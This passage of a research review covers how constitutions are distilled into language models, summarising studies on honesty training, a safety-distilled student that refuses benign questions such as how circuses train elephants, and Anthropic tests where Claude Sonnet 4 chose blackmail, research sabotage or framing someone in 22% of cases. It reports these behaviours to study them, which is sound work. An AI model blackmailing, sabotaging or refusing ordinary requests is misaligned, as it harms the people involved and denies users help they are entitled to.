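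The test had little in common with the training inputs. It used 50 questions that sound professional but make no sense, such as how to restructure code review once an acceptance rate that rises every quarter reaches 100%. A model that has learned to be honest, as the constitution requires, should object to the premise. The researchers also rewrote 50 other questions to make sense, which let them catch models that had learned to object to everything.

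The student trained on its own text rejected clearly more of the nonsense questions and still answered the sensible ones. Baseten reports that this student matched Gemini 3 Pro's score on the test. The student trained on the teacher's text did no better than the original model. Reinforcement learning also brought no improvement, even though a judge with access to the constitution scored each of the student's answers.

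This supports the view that which model generates the text matters most, but the comparison has a flaw. Both versions weighted each sampled token by the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. This weighting estimates the gradient of reverse KL when the student samples the tokens, but when the teacher samples them, the update as described follows neither the forward nor the reverse KL gradient. The off-policy student was therefore trained with a loss suited to on-policy text, and might have done better with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers or with forward KL over the full vocabulary.

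The sample also has only 50 questions, so a rejection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the article describes a single run of each method. The successful student may have learned a principle of honesty, or it may have become more willing to challenge users after training on requests that deserved a challenge. Baseten says the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

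### A teacher that becomes terse

A constitution can change the teacher in ways its writers did not intend. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a safety constitution to Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, and used that model as the teacher for a copy without the constitution. The student generated the training text, and the loss was reverse KL.

The student became safer and much less useful. Its score on one image safety test rose from 69% to 99%. But on another test, judge models rated its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. The answers were shorter, less varied and more likely to follow a stock refusal. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why many people consider them abusive, while the student began by saying that it couldn't help.

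The problem started with the teacher, whose answers became short and cautious once the constitution was in its prompt. Reverse KL made it worse by penalising the long explanations that this teacher seldom wrote. The students' answers shared very few words with the constitution, so the students were not reciting it.

Wen and colleagues also propose a geometric explanation, in which safety and expressiveness are two directions in the model's space of meanings. If the two directions partly oppose each other, pushing the model away from unsafe answers also pushes it towards less expressive ones. This explanation shows how such a collapse could occur, but it assumes that the directions oppose each other.

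Their remedy is to retrain the teacher before distillation. For ordinary questions, they show the teacher the constitution together with the original model's answers, so that it learns to keep its usual style when the constitution is present. For safety questions, stronger models write answers under the constitution, judge models filter them, and the original model rewrites them. The researchers then select a sample that matches the original answers in length. Finally, they distill on-policy from the retrained teacher.

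The table compares the methods on BeaverTails-V, a set of safety questions with images. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons a method won against the original model, which is scored as 50.

| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| On-policy, constitution in the teacher's prompt | 64.5 | 25.0 |
| The same, plus forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 50.8 | 45.9 |
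| Fine-tuning on the prepared answers, without the constitution | 59.6 | 56.5 |
| On-policy from that fine-tuned model, without the constitution | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| On-policy from the retrained teacher, with the constitution | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Adding forward KL restored most of the helpfulness but removed nearly all the gain in safety. Plain fine-tuning on the prepared answers avoided the collapse and improved both scores a little, probably because the researchers had controlled the length and style of the text. But it made this model less safe on two tests where safety depends on the situation in the image.

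The full method did best for Qwen3-VL-4B, but its lead was smaller for InternVL-3.5-8B. There it scored 84.2 for safety and 82.5 for helpfulness, while on-policy training without the constitution scored 79.3 and 84.0.

The student's performance depends on how the retraining is done. Training the teacher for five passes over its data instead of two reduced the student's safety score from 77.8 to 55.7. Leaving out the original model's own answers reduced the student's score from 72.7% to 64.6% on a test of mathematical reasoning with images.

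Strictly speaking, the remedy changes the target, because the student no longer learns to act as the original model would with the constitution, which that model applied badly. A developer should therefore read the prompted teacher's answers before distilling them. If those answers are already too short, copying them more accurately will not make the student more helpful.

### Do copied answers carry the principle?

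Different principles can lead to the same answers. Suppose the cook declines every question about the captain's illness in the training data. One student might learn to protect the captain's privacy, another to avoid medical subjects, and a third to avoid questions about officers. All three could reach zero loss on those examples, but if a passenger asked about the captain's debts, the second would answer and the other two would decline.

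Answers that give reasons narrow the range of rules the student could learn, because it has to reproduce the reasons too. If the cook writes that the captain's health is a private matter, a student that has learned to avoid medical subjects will predict those words badly, and training will correct it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found a large effect of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the harmful option in 22% of cases.

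They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 records of a model facing similar dilemmas. A judge had removed every record in which the model misbehaved, yet the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. They then sampled new records with extra instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions told the model to consider its role carefully, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the method is sampled-output fine-tuning as defined here. Training on the new records lowered the rate to about 3%.

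The model behaved well in both sets of records. With the extra instructions, it discussed its ethical obligations more often, whereas without them it often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, but the result held when the researchers trained on 8,000 records of each kind.

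In their most efficient dataset, which resembled the test less closely, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write difficult situations for each, which produces examples for rare clauses that ordinary conversations would not cover. They instructed Claude to follow the constitution when answering, then had it reread each exchange with only the relevant section in context and rewrite the answer to fit that section better.

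| Training text | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, values in the prompt during sampling | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, more text | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, answers rewritten | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | | 19% |

The advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text. The last row suggests why the choice between single tokens and full distributions may matter less for a constitution. A model instructed to follow the constitution wrote the first answers, and training on them achieved little. Most of the improvement came from rewriting them. Matching the model's probabilities for the first answers would have reproduced a weak target more accurately.

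The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Models trained on dilemmas like those in the test improved on the test but much less on the audit. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. This resembles fine-tuning on the prompt. In Askell and colleagues' counting experiment, that method taught a model to produce similar text instead of acting on it. But Kutasov and colleagues used numerous and varied documents, many of which described an AI acting on its values, and then trained the models on conversations. Together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, the documents reduced the blackmail rate from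 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less often. This is some evidence that they adopted the constitution rather than only memorising it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

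Documents can also influence what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about a set of principles before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could learn different values, depending on which principles the texts described. This supports the argument that examples alone don't determine which principle a model learns.

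OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents about aligned and misaligned AI. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse on tests close to their content, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests with conversations and tasks, the kind of document made little difference. These results show that the benefit depends on the documents and on the training that follows. They do not directly contradict Anthropic's results, because the documents were not about a constitution.

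In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier successes came from a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues had warned that other situations might still produce harmful behaviour. A developer who distills a constitution should therefore test each important clause in situations that look nothing like the training inputs. For example, the developer could ask the cook to draft the captain's letter of resignation.
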